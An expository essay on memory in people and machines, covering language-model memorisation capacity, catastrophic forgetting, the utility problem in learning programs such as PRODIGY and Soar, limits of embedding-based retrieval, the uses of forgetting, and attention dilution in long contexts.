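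They chose each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, specifying one such token takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. With a model, it takes only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If p is one half, one bit is enough, so the weights must be supplying the other ten. For a dataset of T tokens:

memorised bits = 11T − (sum of −log₂ p over all T tokens)

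Like Ebbinghaus's method, this measures memory by what it saves.

Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on larger and larger datasets. The models memorised small datasets completely. Past a certain size, adding more data no longer increased the number of bits memorised, and Morris and colleagues took this ceiling as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,000 sequences of 64 tokens. Most of the models could store between 3 and 4 bits per weight, and the headline figure is 3.6. Each weight took up 16 bits on the computer, so less than a quarter of the space stored the data. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

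The smaller version of Llama 3 has 8 billion weights. At 3.6 bits each, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is roughly 29 times Landauer's figure for a person. But it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over that text, its capacity would be one bit for every 520 tokens, enough to store the answer to one yes-or-no question for about every page.

This estimate extrapolates from models of at most 20 million weights to one 400 times larger. The number of bits per weight also depends on what the model has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels gave only about 0.78 bits per weight. Even at that rate, the Llama model could store about 6 billion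 bits, several times Landauer's total. However, his method counts what people remember from ordinary experience, while these experiments fill a network with random data.

Storing facts in weights also takes a large model and repeated training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the material to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a free online database. Anyone can download the database and keep an exact copy on a disk.

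Because a model cannot keep most of its training text, it has to rely on patterns that many passages share. When Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to real text, their models memorised individual passages until their capacity was nearly full. The models became better at predicting text they had not seen only when the datasets were too large to memorise. One explanation is that a model without room for separate passages must store what they have in common, in which case losing detail would be part of how it learns.

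### When a model can recite a passage

To recite a passage, a model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, and the software picks tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of producing 100 tokens without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. A model can therefore predict each token of a text quite well and still usually fail to recite it without an error.

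Repetition makes the biggest difference to what a model memorises. A famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages leaves a much stronger trace in the weights than a blog post that appears once. People also memorise by repetition, and Dros needed about 31 readings to learn a typical row of 13 syllables. A larger model can store more of each passage, and a longer quotation in the user's request helps the model recall the passage by making it clearer which text should follow.

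Morris and colleagues tested whether models could recite ordinary web text they had been trained on, after carefully removing duplicates. When the training set was very small, a model given the first 32 tokens of a passage always produced the rest. The success rate fell as the training set grew. With the largest sets, the models completed passages from their training no more often than passages they had never seen, so the successes came from good prediction rather than memory. Commercial models can still recite some texts because real training data contain many repeated passages.

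A model can retain traces of a passage that it cannot recite. Morris and colleagues also tried to tell from a model's predictions whether a given passage had been in its training data. In some cases they scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the model could not reproduce any of the passages. Similarly, people can recognise a photograph that they could not have described from memory.

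### Why models do not keep learning

Developers have several reasons for not adjusting a model's weights after every conversation. One copy of the weights can serve many users at once, which would be much harder if each user's conversations produced a different set. Updating weights also takes more computation than using them. Conversations contain mistakes, private details and deliberate attempts to mislead the model. Developers would also have to test the model again after each change.

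New training can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show how this happens. Its answer to a question is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers that represent the question. Question A is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Question B is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0.

1. Both weights start at zero. Training on A raises them equally until each is 1, and the model then answers A correctly, because 1 + 1 = 2.
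2. The developer now trains the model on B alone. Its answer to B is 1, which is too high. The second weight has no effect on B, so training changes only the first weight and lowers it to 0.
3. The model now answers B correctly, but its answer to A has dropped from 2 to 1.

During the second step there was no penalty for getting A wrong, because A was no longer in the training data. A model can forget this way long before it runs out of capacity. This one would answer both questions correctly if its first weight were 0 and its second were 2, and training on A and B together would find those values.

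A large model has billions of weights, and each contributes to many answers, so training it on legal documents might make it worse at chemistry. The damage depends on how far the weights move and how much the new material conflicts with the old. People forget too, but someone who learns Spanish does not usually forget how to do arithmetic.

Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material in with the new, but they have to keep the old material and train on it again. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in use it can still change answers that used to be right.

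### Scoring memory for new experiences

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10 points, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

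Of the ten points for this ability, four were for linking things, such as a person met yesterday and her name, three were for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three were for exact recall, for example of an address mentioned earlier in the day. On a separate measure of retrieving stored knowledge, both models scored 4 out of 10, all for producing ideas and words fluently and none for accuracy, because both often invented facts.

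Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide the lack of a lasting memory. A context window can hold all of a program's code, but filling it takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it is inadequate for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Search can retrieve facts from a database, but in their view it cannot replace a memory that develops with use.

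In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving all ten abilities equal weight. With equal weights, a system that could never retain anything new might still score 90 out of 100, and he questions whether anyone should call it generally intelligent.

The score of zero also depends on what counts as memory. Many chatbots now have a memory feature, which saves notes or past conversations in an external store and copies the relevant ones into the context window when the user returns, without changing the weights. If the user asks for last week's shopping list, a saved note will work as well as a memory, and probably better, since the note will not have changed. Many of the example items from Hendrycks and colleagues test this kind of recall, so a model with a good memory feature might pass them. Excluding notes makes sense for testing an unaided mind, but it makes the score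 a poor guide to what the whole system can remember.

Notes are less useful for retaining skills. After six months in a job, an employee may be able to tell which complaints are serious, even if she can write down only some of the signs she relies on. A model with six months of notes has to reread them each time, and it can learn only from what fits in its context window. Memory features have not removed this limitation, and in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the weaknesses of current models.

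Digital storage gives a machine one part of "perfect memory", the ability to preserve data exactly. This applies to files, to the text in a context window while it lasts, and to a model's weights. A computer can copy the weights without error, but they hold only an inexact record of what the model read. Learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge depends on how the mind is designed, and current language models do it poorly.

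An uploaded brain would probably be better at learning, because it would learn as a living brain does, though it would also forget like one. Its operators could recover what it had forgotten from a saved copy. Restoring last year's copy would erase everything the upload had learned since, so it would be better to run the old copy on another computer and ask it for what the upload had forgotten.

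## The cost of finding the right memory

A computer with a large memory can fetch an item almost instantly if it has the item's location. Often, though, it has only a problem to solve and must work out which stored facts are relevant, which can take far longer than reading them. An upload that wanted to consult last year's copy of itself would face the same difficulty, because it would first have to know what to ask.

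### Addresses and relevance

In the machine Turing described, an instruction could fetch the number in position 6809 without checking any other position. A program can also calculate a position from a customer's name, store her record there and repeat the calculation to find it later. Finding a record this way takes about as long with 10 million customers as with 1,000. Even an alphabetical list is quick to search, because each comparison with the middle entry rules out half of the remaining names, so 24 comparisons are enough for 10 million names.

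These methods work only for someone who has the exact name. An engineer who wants to know why a pump failed on a cold morning has no exact name to look up. The most useful note in the firm's files may be a three-year-old one saying that a supplier had changed the rubber in a seal, and it may mention neither pumps nor weather. To see that the note matters, the engineer has to know that the pump contains one of those seals and that some kinds of rubber stiffen in the cold.

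The philosopher Daniel Dennett made up a story about this difficulty in 1984. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room, but the battery is on a wagon with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out and blows up. Its designers build another robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about the wagon's wheels, when the bomb goes off. The designers then teach a robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It finds thousands that it can ignore, but it is still outside the room when the bomb goes off, because even irrelevant facts take time to check.

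A quick test for relevance saves time, but its false matches add up in a large store. Suppose that one item is relevant to a problem and that the test wrongly picks out one in every 10,000 irrelevant items. In a store of 10,000 items, it gives about one false match, so about half of its matches are right. In a store of 10 million, it gives about 1,000 false matches along with the relevant item. Someone who needed a second to check each match might spend nearly 17 minutes on them.

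A more detailed question can make up for this. If each added detail fits only half of the remaining irrelevant items, ten details cut 1,000 false matches to about one. A store 1,000 times larger therefore needs only ten more such details, and it is also more likely to contain the answer. But the engineer may not know ten more details, and false matches tend to resemble the right item in most respects. For example, a note about a different seal from the same supplier would fit nearly all ten details.

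### When learning slows a program down

In the 1980s researchers built programs that learned from the problems they solved, and found that some got slower as they learned. PRODIGY, a planning program developed at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and stored a rule for making similar choices later. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) pointed out in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that such rules must save more time in total than the program spends testing whether they apply, including the times when they don't.

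Steven Minton put this into a formula in his work on PRODIGY:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

For example, a rule might save 2 seconds in the 1% of problems where it applies but take 0.05 seconds to test on every problem. Its utility is 2 × 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.03, so knowing the rule slows the program by an average of 0.03 seconds per problem. Although the rule is correct, it would have to apply in 2.5% of problems to save as much time as it takes to test. A thousand rules like it would add an average of 30 seconds to each problem. Researchers called this the utility problem.

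A faster computer reduces the loss but doesn't turn it into a gain, because it divides the time saved and the time spent by the same factor. PRODIGY instead simplified its new rules to make them faster to test, tracked how much time each one saved and used, and discarded those that used more than they saved. Zito-Wolf reports in a *Book Review* (1991) that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. On tasks such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs, the learned rules made it two to three times faster, nearly as fast as with handwritten rules.

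Zito-Wolf also noticed that poor rules could dilute the savings credited to good ones, so the program sometimes misjudged which to keep. The method did not suit every kind of problem either. Etzioni (1990) argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that it relied on finding nonrecursive explanations, which do not use themselves as a step, and that small changes in how people described a problem to the program could matter a great deal.

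Soar, a program that its designers hoped would become capable of general intelligence, could run into trouble after learning only a handful of rules. When it solved part of a problem, it stored the result as a rule called a chunk, so that it could skip that part next time. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect on eight tasks. The chunks reduced the number of steps in every task by a factor of between 5 and 14, but they also made each step slower. Four of the tasks show how much the balance varied:

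| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in steps | Increase in time per step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | about 25 times | 4 times slower |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 times | about 17 times | about 3 times slower |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | about 2 times | 5 times faster |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | about 1.1 times | 10 times faster |

Half of the eight tasks took longer after learning, one of them by only about 1%. These were the only such cases among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, so chunks that took very long to test were rare. But they show that learning can slow a system down even when its store is small. Soar slowed down fourfold on the magic square after learning five chunks, because even a single chunk could take very long to test.

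Some rules took a long time to test because they contained variables. If a rule applies only when one point on a map is ten steps from another, the program has to look for a route between them. If every point leads to three others, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes of ten steps from the starting point, and the program may have to follow most of them before it finds that the rule doesn't apply. The matching problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the time needed. Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting what rules could express, so that the time needed to test a chunk grew at most in proportion to its length. The restriction also made some tasks less convenient to describe to Soar.

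Other programs improved when they lost knowledge. Markovitch and Scott (1988), in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, studied a program that learned to search a network of possible states, such as the positions in a puzzle. Most of what it learned hurt its performance, even though it was correct and came from similar problems. Deleting items at random sometimes improved performance substantially. The value of an item also depended on what else the program knew. For instance, if it already has a good shortcut to a position, a second one takes time to consider and saves little.

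Random deletion is crude because it removes good items along with bad ones. *Information Filtering* (Markovitch and Scott, 1993) described a more selective remedy. Its program, Lassy, stored results it had already proved, called lemmas, to shorten later proofs. When a statement has no proof, lemmas cannot help, but a program may try many of them before it gives up. Markovitch and Scott added a filter that blocked the use of lemmas on steps that would probably fail, so Lassy could keep its lemmas and waste less time on them.

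PRODIGY, Soar and Lassy all ran on digital computers and stored their rules exactly. Their memories did not fade, but each system could become slower as it stored more rules.

### Searching by meaning

A language model with an external store faces a modern form of this problem. Searching for the words in a question would miss the note about the seal, so many systems search by meaning. A neural network turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and documents with similar meanings get similar vectors. The network turns the question into a vector too. The computer then scores each document by multiplying its vector and the question's vector number by number and adding up the results, and it returns the documents with the highest scores. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, each comparison takes about 2,000 operations, so a fast chip can compare a question with millions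 of documents in under a second.

Vectors with a fixed number of dimensions cannot group documents in every way a question might require. If the vectors have two dimensions and are all the same length, the documents lie on a circle, and the two documents closest to any question are always neighbours on that circle. Five documents make ten pairs, but only five of those pairs are neighbours, so no question can retrieve any of the other five.

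Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for vectors of any length. They considered a store of n documents in which every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some question, and required each right document to score at least 2γ higher than any wrong one. If C(n, k) is the number of such sets and d is the number of entries in each vector, then:

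C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The proof is short:

1. Every set needs its own question vector. If two questions call for different sets, some document A belongs only to the first set and some document B only to the second.
2. The first question must score A above B by at least 2γ, and the second must score B above A by as much. This is possible only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ drawn around all the question vectors therefore do not overlap, and since each question vector has length 1, they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
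4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of current models, the limit is 11ᵈ. A hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, which is more than 11³ (1,331) but less than 11⁴ (14,641), so the vectors need at least four entries. To return any 100 documents out of a million, the vectors need at least 425 entries, and to return any 1,000, at least 3,296. Most web search systems use fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

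The true requirement is higher than those minimums. Weller and colleagues also had a computer adjust the vectors freely, without requiring them to represent language, until every pair could be retrieved correctly. A hundred documents then needed about 18 entries per vector instead of four. From small experiments like this one, they extrapolated that vectors with 1,024 entries could handle every pair among at most about four million documents.

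People ask only a tiny fraction of the questions that such a count allows for, so the proof alone doesn't show that ordinary searches will fail. The LIMIT test, from the same paper, uses very simple questions. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what a made-up person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" The right answer to each question is a pair of people from the same group of 46. That group has 1,035 possible pairs, so the test uses nearly all of them.

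The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents when they could return 100 per question. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best model found less than 60% of the right ones when it could return two, and no model found them all with 20. Training a model on similar questions raised the share it found in its first ten results from near zero to at most 2.8%, so unfamiliar material was not the main cause of the failures.

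The limit in the proof cannot explain the failures on the small version. Freely placed vectors solved it with only 12 entries each, while the vectors of the tested models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Longer vectors improved the scores, but Weller and colleagues concluded that the models must have other weaknesses. Better training or design might remove those weaknesses, but the limit would remain for any system that uses one vector per document.

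### What better search costs

The simplest alternative is BM25, a method from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. In effect, it turns each word into an address where the computer keeps a list of the documents that contain it. BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but it depends on the question and the document using the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, compared with about 39% for one of the embedding models.

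A system can also store a separate vector for each token. One model that does this did much better on the test than models with one vector per document, though it was still far from solving it. The main drawback is the extra storage. A document of 300 tokens, with 128 numbers for each, requires 38,400 numbers, nearly 40 times as many as a single vector of 1,024.

Reading everything works best, at least on a small scale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. With 10 million passages of 200 tokens each, though, the model would have to read 2 billion tokens, far more than any context window holds. Many systems therefore use a fast search to pick perhaps 100 candidates, and a language model then reads those 20,000 tokens and ranks the candidates. The language model cannot recover a document that the fast search has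 missed. On the full LIMIT test, a language model that relied on the embedding models for its candidates would never have seen most of the right documents.

An agent can search several times and change its question as it learns more. It might first find a parts list showing that the pump has a rubber seal, then search for news about the seal, which makes the note much easier to find. But each search takes time, and everything the agent retrieves adds to its context window, where similar passages can interfere with one another. The agent must also recognise that its first results don't answer the question.

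### Forgetting what is unlikely to matter

People have to search their memories too, and forgetting may make the search easier. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork argued in 1988 that forgetting keeps out-of-date information, such as an old phone number or where someone parked yesterday, from interfering with current information. If so, human forgetting is partly a solution to the utility problem, and a machine that never forgot would have to solve it another way.

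If forgetting makes memory more efficient, people should forget things at about the rate at which they stop needing them. John Anderson and Lael Schooler tested this prediction in 1991 by counting how often words appeared in New York Times headlines and in adults' speech to young children, and how often particular people sent Anderson email. In all three records, the longer it had been since a word or correspondent last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. The chance fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly, much like the forgetting curves that Ebbinghaus and his successors measured. Words that had come up often were also more likely to come up again, just as people better remember things they encounter often.

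In Anderson's theory, memory works like a search that tries the most promising items first and stops when another try is no longer worthwhile. If p is the chance that the next item is the one needed, G the value of finding it and C the cost of looking, the search should stop when pG is less than C. Minton's formula is similar but uses how often an item is used instead of the chance that it is needed.

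The match between the curves is good evidence that human forgetting suits the environment, but weaker evidence that evolution shaped it to do so, because curves of this shape can arise in other ways. For example, if some memories fade quickly and others slowly, their average strength drops fast and then levels off, even if no single memory does.

Schooler and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2005 that some forgetting can improve judgements. They built a model of memory and used it to judge which of two German cities was larger. When the model recognised only one, it chose that one, which usually works because newspapers write more about large cities. The rule can't help someone who recognises both. Of the 4,950 pairs that can be made from 100 cities, someone who recognises 50 cities can use the rule on 2,500 (50 × 50), while someone who recognises 90 can use it on only 900. The model did best when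 it forgot at a moderate rate, because forgetting the less-mentioned cities kept the rule usable.

Forgetting helps only when the populations are unknown. A machine with a table of city populations would look up both cities and be right nearly every time. Even without the table, a machine with a full record of how often each city appeared in the news could compare the counts for every pair, so it would not need the rule of thumb that forgetting improves.

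### Forgetting and generalisation

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that the purpose of memory is to support good decisions, and that preserving the past exactly can make decisions worse. A shopkeeper who remembers that the last three rainy Tuesdays happened to be busy may order too much for the next one. Engineers call this overfitting. They can prevent it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight in a network slightly at each step of training, so that only weights the data keep reinforcing stay large. Richards and Frankland compared this to forgetting in the brain. In experiments they cited, the growth of new neurons after learning made mice forget some of what they had learned, but also made it easier for them to learn something that conflicted with it.

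This argument is stronger than the one about cities, because a mind does need general patterns as well as details. Morris and colleagues' models began to do well on unseen text only once they had too much data to memorise. But weight decay removes details from the network, not from the training data on the disk, which a developer can later use to train a different model. Generalising requires a summary that leaves out details, but the original can be kept alongside it.

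In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) proposes a way to tell a summary of this kind from a list. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed size can produce an unlimited number of answers. A table of products of single digits has 100 entries, while long multiplication can be described in about a page and works for numbers of any length. This is only one author's definition, but it shows why a machine can have both kinds of memory. A machine that knows the method loses nothing by also keeping the table, as long as it doesn't spend too much time searching it.

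### People with exceptional memories

If a good memory were bad for thinking, we should see the harm in people with exceptional memories. The most famous case is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for about thirty years from the 1920s and called S. He could repeat long tables of numbers, sometimes many years after seeing them. He turned each item into a vivid image and placed the images along a street he knew. Once he left an egg out of a list, even though it was still in his memory, because he had imagined it against a white wall and overlooked it on his mental walk.

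Luria described several drawbacks of S.'s memory. S. found faces hard to recognise because they seemed to change all the time, and metaphors confused him because he pictured them literally. He could memorise rows of digits such as 1234, 2345 and 3456 without noticing the pattern. As a stage performer, he worried that tables from earlier shows would come back to him at the wrong moment, so he tried writing them down and burning the paper.

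S. fits the theory that forgetting helps abstraction, but he is weak evidence for it. He was one man, and his trouble with metaphors may have come from the intensity of his images more than from how long he kept them. The tables from earlier shows are better evidence, because there he clearly had trouble choosing between similar stored items.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since their youth. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 of them for false memories, along with 38 people with ordinary memories. Both groups remembered a word list as including related words that were not on it. After seeing a slideshow and then receiving misleading information about it, the people with exceptional memories had more false memories overall than the others. The two groups were about equally likely to say they had seen nonexistent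 film of a plane crash.

These people seem to rebuild the past from fragments, as Bartlett thought everyone does, though usually very well. We can therefore learn little from their mistakes about a memory made of exact files. A computer that opens a file listing the words in an experiment will not add a related word. A language model that answers from its weights is a closer comparison, because the weights do not keep an exact record either.

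### Whether narrow limits produce abstraction

Griffiths applies a similar argument to thinking in general. People often solve a problem by setting subgoals, but he argues that intelligence does not require this, because a mind with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have sometimes found the moves of AI programs alien because the moves had no immediate goal that the experts could see. The programs chose those moves for a small expected advantage many moves later.

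Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They learn a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work in stages, such as completing one side first, and the method fits in a short booklet. Any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but these shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table.

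A complete table would need an entry for each of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements. At one byte per entry, it would fill about 43 million one-terabyte disks. In practice, programs that find short solutions combine a search with much smaller tables that exploit regularities in the cube. The example therefore shows that more computing power changes which abstractions are worth having, but not that a machine could do without them, because even a simple toy has too many arrangements to list them all conveniently.

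Genewein and colleagues relay Lawrence's argument that people need abstractions because they can communicate so little of what they think. Someone telling a colleague about a month's work has to reduce it to a few sentences, whereas two machines could exchange all their files.

But the machine that received the files would then have to search them. If only one file in a million bears on its problem, it would get the many false matches described earlier, and a good summary is one of the most efficient ways to find the right file. Fast communication therefore removes one reason to form abstractions, but machines would still have reason to form them for searching. Their abstractions might differ from people's, since a summary designed for searching need not be one that a person could follow.

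### Keeping the record and ranking it

A machine can get most of the benefits of forgetting by keeping everything and ranking old items lower. Anderson's later model of human memory, ACT-R, suggests one way to do this. Each use strengthens a memory, and the effect of each use fades with time. In a common version of the model, a use t days ago contributes 1/√t, and the program adds up the contributions. An item used yesterday and four days ago gets 1 + 1/2, or 1.5.

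The same example shows how such a ranking can fail. Someone might have dialled an old phone number every day for 100 days and stopped 400 days ago. Those calls still add up to about 4.7, so the old number outranks a new one dialled twice this week. The new number would need about nine days of daily calls to catch up. People make this kind of mistake when they give a former address or type an old password. A machine can avoid it by storing a note that the new number replaces the old one, if a person or program has noticed the change.

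In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a ranking of this general kind for 25 simulated characters controlled by a language model. Each character had a complete diary, and the software ranked the entries by how recently the character had used them, how important they were and how relevant they were to the situation. The recency score fell by 0.5% for every hour of simulated time, to 89% of its starting value after a day and about 3% after a month. An old entry could still come up if it was relevant or important enough.

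A machine that keeps everything has a larger store, but it doesn't need to search all of it every time. It can keep recent and frequently used items in a small store and search the full archive only when that fails. If searching the small store takes one unit of time, searching the archive takes 50, and the small store is enough 95% of the time, the average search takes 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5 units, compared with 50 for searching the archive every time. This method helps less if the small store often returns something plausible but wrong, because the machine may then stop without searching the archive.

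Human memories can also survive being forgotten. Ebbinghaus relearned lists faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recite them. The Bjorks distinguish between how well a memory is stored and how easily a person can retrieve it, and they hold that much of what people forget is still stored but hard to retrieve. A machine that lowers the rank of old items does something similar, but its operators can reverse it. If a company's lawyers need the addresses it used ten years ago, an engineer can change the ranking and run the search again, whereas a person can only try to remember.

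Any digital mind can keep an exact archive, but not every digital mind has a way to search it. Engineers can index a language model's external store because it is text. An upload's memories would be spread across trillions of emulated synapses, and nobody knows how to find a forgotten name in a saved copy except by running the copy and asking it.

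## Distraction in people and in language models

People and language models can both fail to use information that is in front of them. A driver thinking about dinner may look at a red light and not stop, and a language model may answer with last month's price although this month's is in its context window. Language models do not get bored, but they can be distracted, although Yudkowsky wrote that computer programs are free from both problems. The causes have little to do with those of human distraction.

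### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft spent hours looking for the faint echoes of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long a person could keep this up. He built a clock with a blank face and a pointer that jumped forward once a second. About one jump in 150 was twice as long as usual, and volunteers had to press a key when they saw one. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the long jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% by the end of a two-hour watch.

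The long jumps were as easy to see at the end as at the start, so the decline came from a change in the watchers. A telephone call urging them to do better restored their performance for a while, and a half-hour break after each half hour on watch largely prevented the decline. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think the task is so dull that attention drifts, while others think constant watching is hard work that uses up a limited resource. Both explanations are consistent with the benefit of breaks.

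Some of the decline may be sensible. If long jumps are rare, most doubtful jumps are ordinary ones, so it is reasonable for a watcher to demand more evidence before pressing the key, even though this means missing more real signals. In 1964 Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley found that detection fell more steeply when the practice session had contained many more signals than the real watch. A digital mind that adjusted its expectations in the same way would also miss more signals as it learned how rare they were, even without being tired.

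### Wandering minds

Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. Their minds were wandering on 47% of these occasions. The figure depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Paul Seli and colleagues (2018) let people choose from a range of answers instead of yes or no, the estimate varied from about 10% to about 60%, depending on which answers counted as wandering.

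Mind-wandering does the most harm when it happens during something important. In 2008 Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues had people read a Sherlock Holmes story and occasionally interrupted them to ask where their thoughts were. Readers whose minds had wandered while they were reading important clues were less likely to identify the villain.

Stray thoughts can be useful, because people often use them to plan. Someone doing a dull job may remember an unpaid bill, for example. A machine can get the same benefit from a scheduled reminder, without interrupting its other work.

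### About four items at a time

Even when paying full attention, adults can hold only about four items in working memory if they can't rehearse or group them, according to the psychologist Nelson Cowan's 2001 review of a wide range of experiments. George Miller's more famous 1956 estimate of about seven drew on tasks such as repeating digits, in which people can rehearse and group the items. A familiar group can count as one item, which is why 1945 is easier to remember than four unrelated digits.

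A common test briefly shows a person N coloured squares and then asks whether one of them has changed colour. If the person remembers k of the squares, the chance that the tested square is one of them is k/N, and the answer will then be right. Otherwise the person guesses, and answers "changed" with some probability g. If H is the share of real changes the person reports and F the share of unchanged squares the person wrongly reports as changed, then:

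H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g

F = (1 − k/N)g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses and gives k = N(H − F). Someone who sees eight squares, reports 65% of the changes and gives false alarms 15% of the time has a k of 8 × 0.5, or 4. Some psychologists argue that people don't have a fixed number of places but spread a limited resource over all the squares, remembering each one less precisely as the number grows. The capacity is very small on both accounts.

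Many current models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they can access far more information at once than a person can hold in mind. However, they may not be able to use all of it reliably.

### Why a language model does not tire

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so answering a million requests doesn't change it. The same text produces the same probabilities at any time of day, apart from tiny differences in rounding. An operator could give a model Mackworth's test by sending each jump of the pointer as a separate request. The model would be as likely to make a mistake on the 7,200th jump, two hours later, as on the first.

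If the operator put all the jumps into one conversation, however, the error rate could change, because each jump would add to the text the model had to process. A model's performance can therefore decline during a long job because of the accumulated text, not the hours worked. Starting a new conversation eliminates the problem but also discards everything in the old one.

### How attention spreads out

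Language models have a component called attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the present calculation. For every token, the model calculates two lists of numbers: a key, which represents what the token is about, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The current position has a third list, the query, which represents what the calculation needs. Comparing the query with a key, in the same way as an embedding search compares a question with a document, gives that token a score, s. A formula called softmax then turns the scores of all n tokens into weights:

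weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Every token gets some weight, however irrelevant it is.

In a simple case, one target token scores 5 points more than each of the distractors. Since e⁵ is about 148, the target counts for as much as 148 distractors. That gives it 60% of the weight among 100 distractors but only 1.5% among 10,000:

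| Distractors | Target's weight with a lead of 5 | Target's weight with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2% |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the target token's score must be about ln N higher than the others' to get half of the attention weight among N tokens. The required lead is 9.2 for 10,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

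Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention of this kind must eventually spread out as the number of tokens, n, grows. If every score lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, the top of the fraction is at most e^M and the bottom is at least n × e^m. No token's weight can therefore exceed e^(M − m)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A model with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary can produce scores only within some fixed range, so this limit applies to it. Veličković's team also trained a small network to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as the team repeatedly doubled the set size.

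The proof does not show how soon this happens in practice. A model has many attention heads, each with its own queries and keys, and training can make some much sharper than others. When Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 points. A head with that gap can give any one of those tokens at most about 7% of its weight. But the widest gap was 14.8 points, enough for one token to get half the weight among 2.6 million others.

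A small weight is not always harmful either. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a model can learn to cancel what irrelevant tokens contribute. If those tokens add nothing that later layers use, the target's 1.5% may be enough.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 0.6 billion weights. They put documents in its context window and asked for the code number of the one that answered a question. On one standard set of web questions, the model was right 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents but only 0.2% of the time with about a million. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model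 gave the right answer, so the model had some information about which document was right, but that information did not determine its output.

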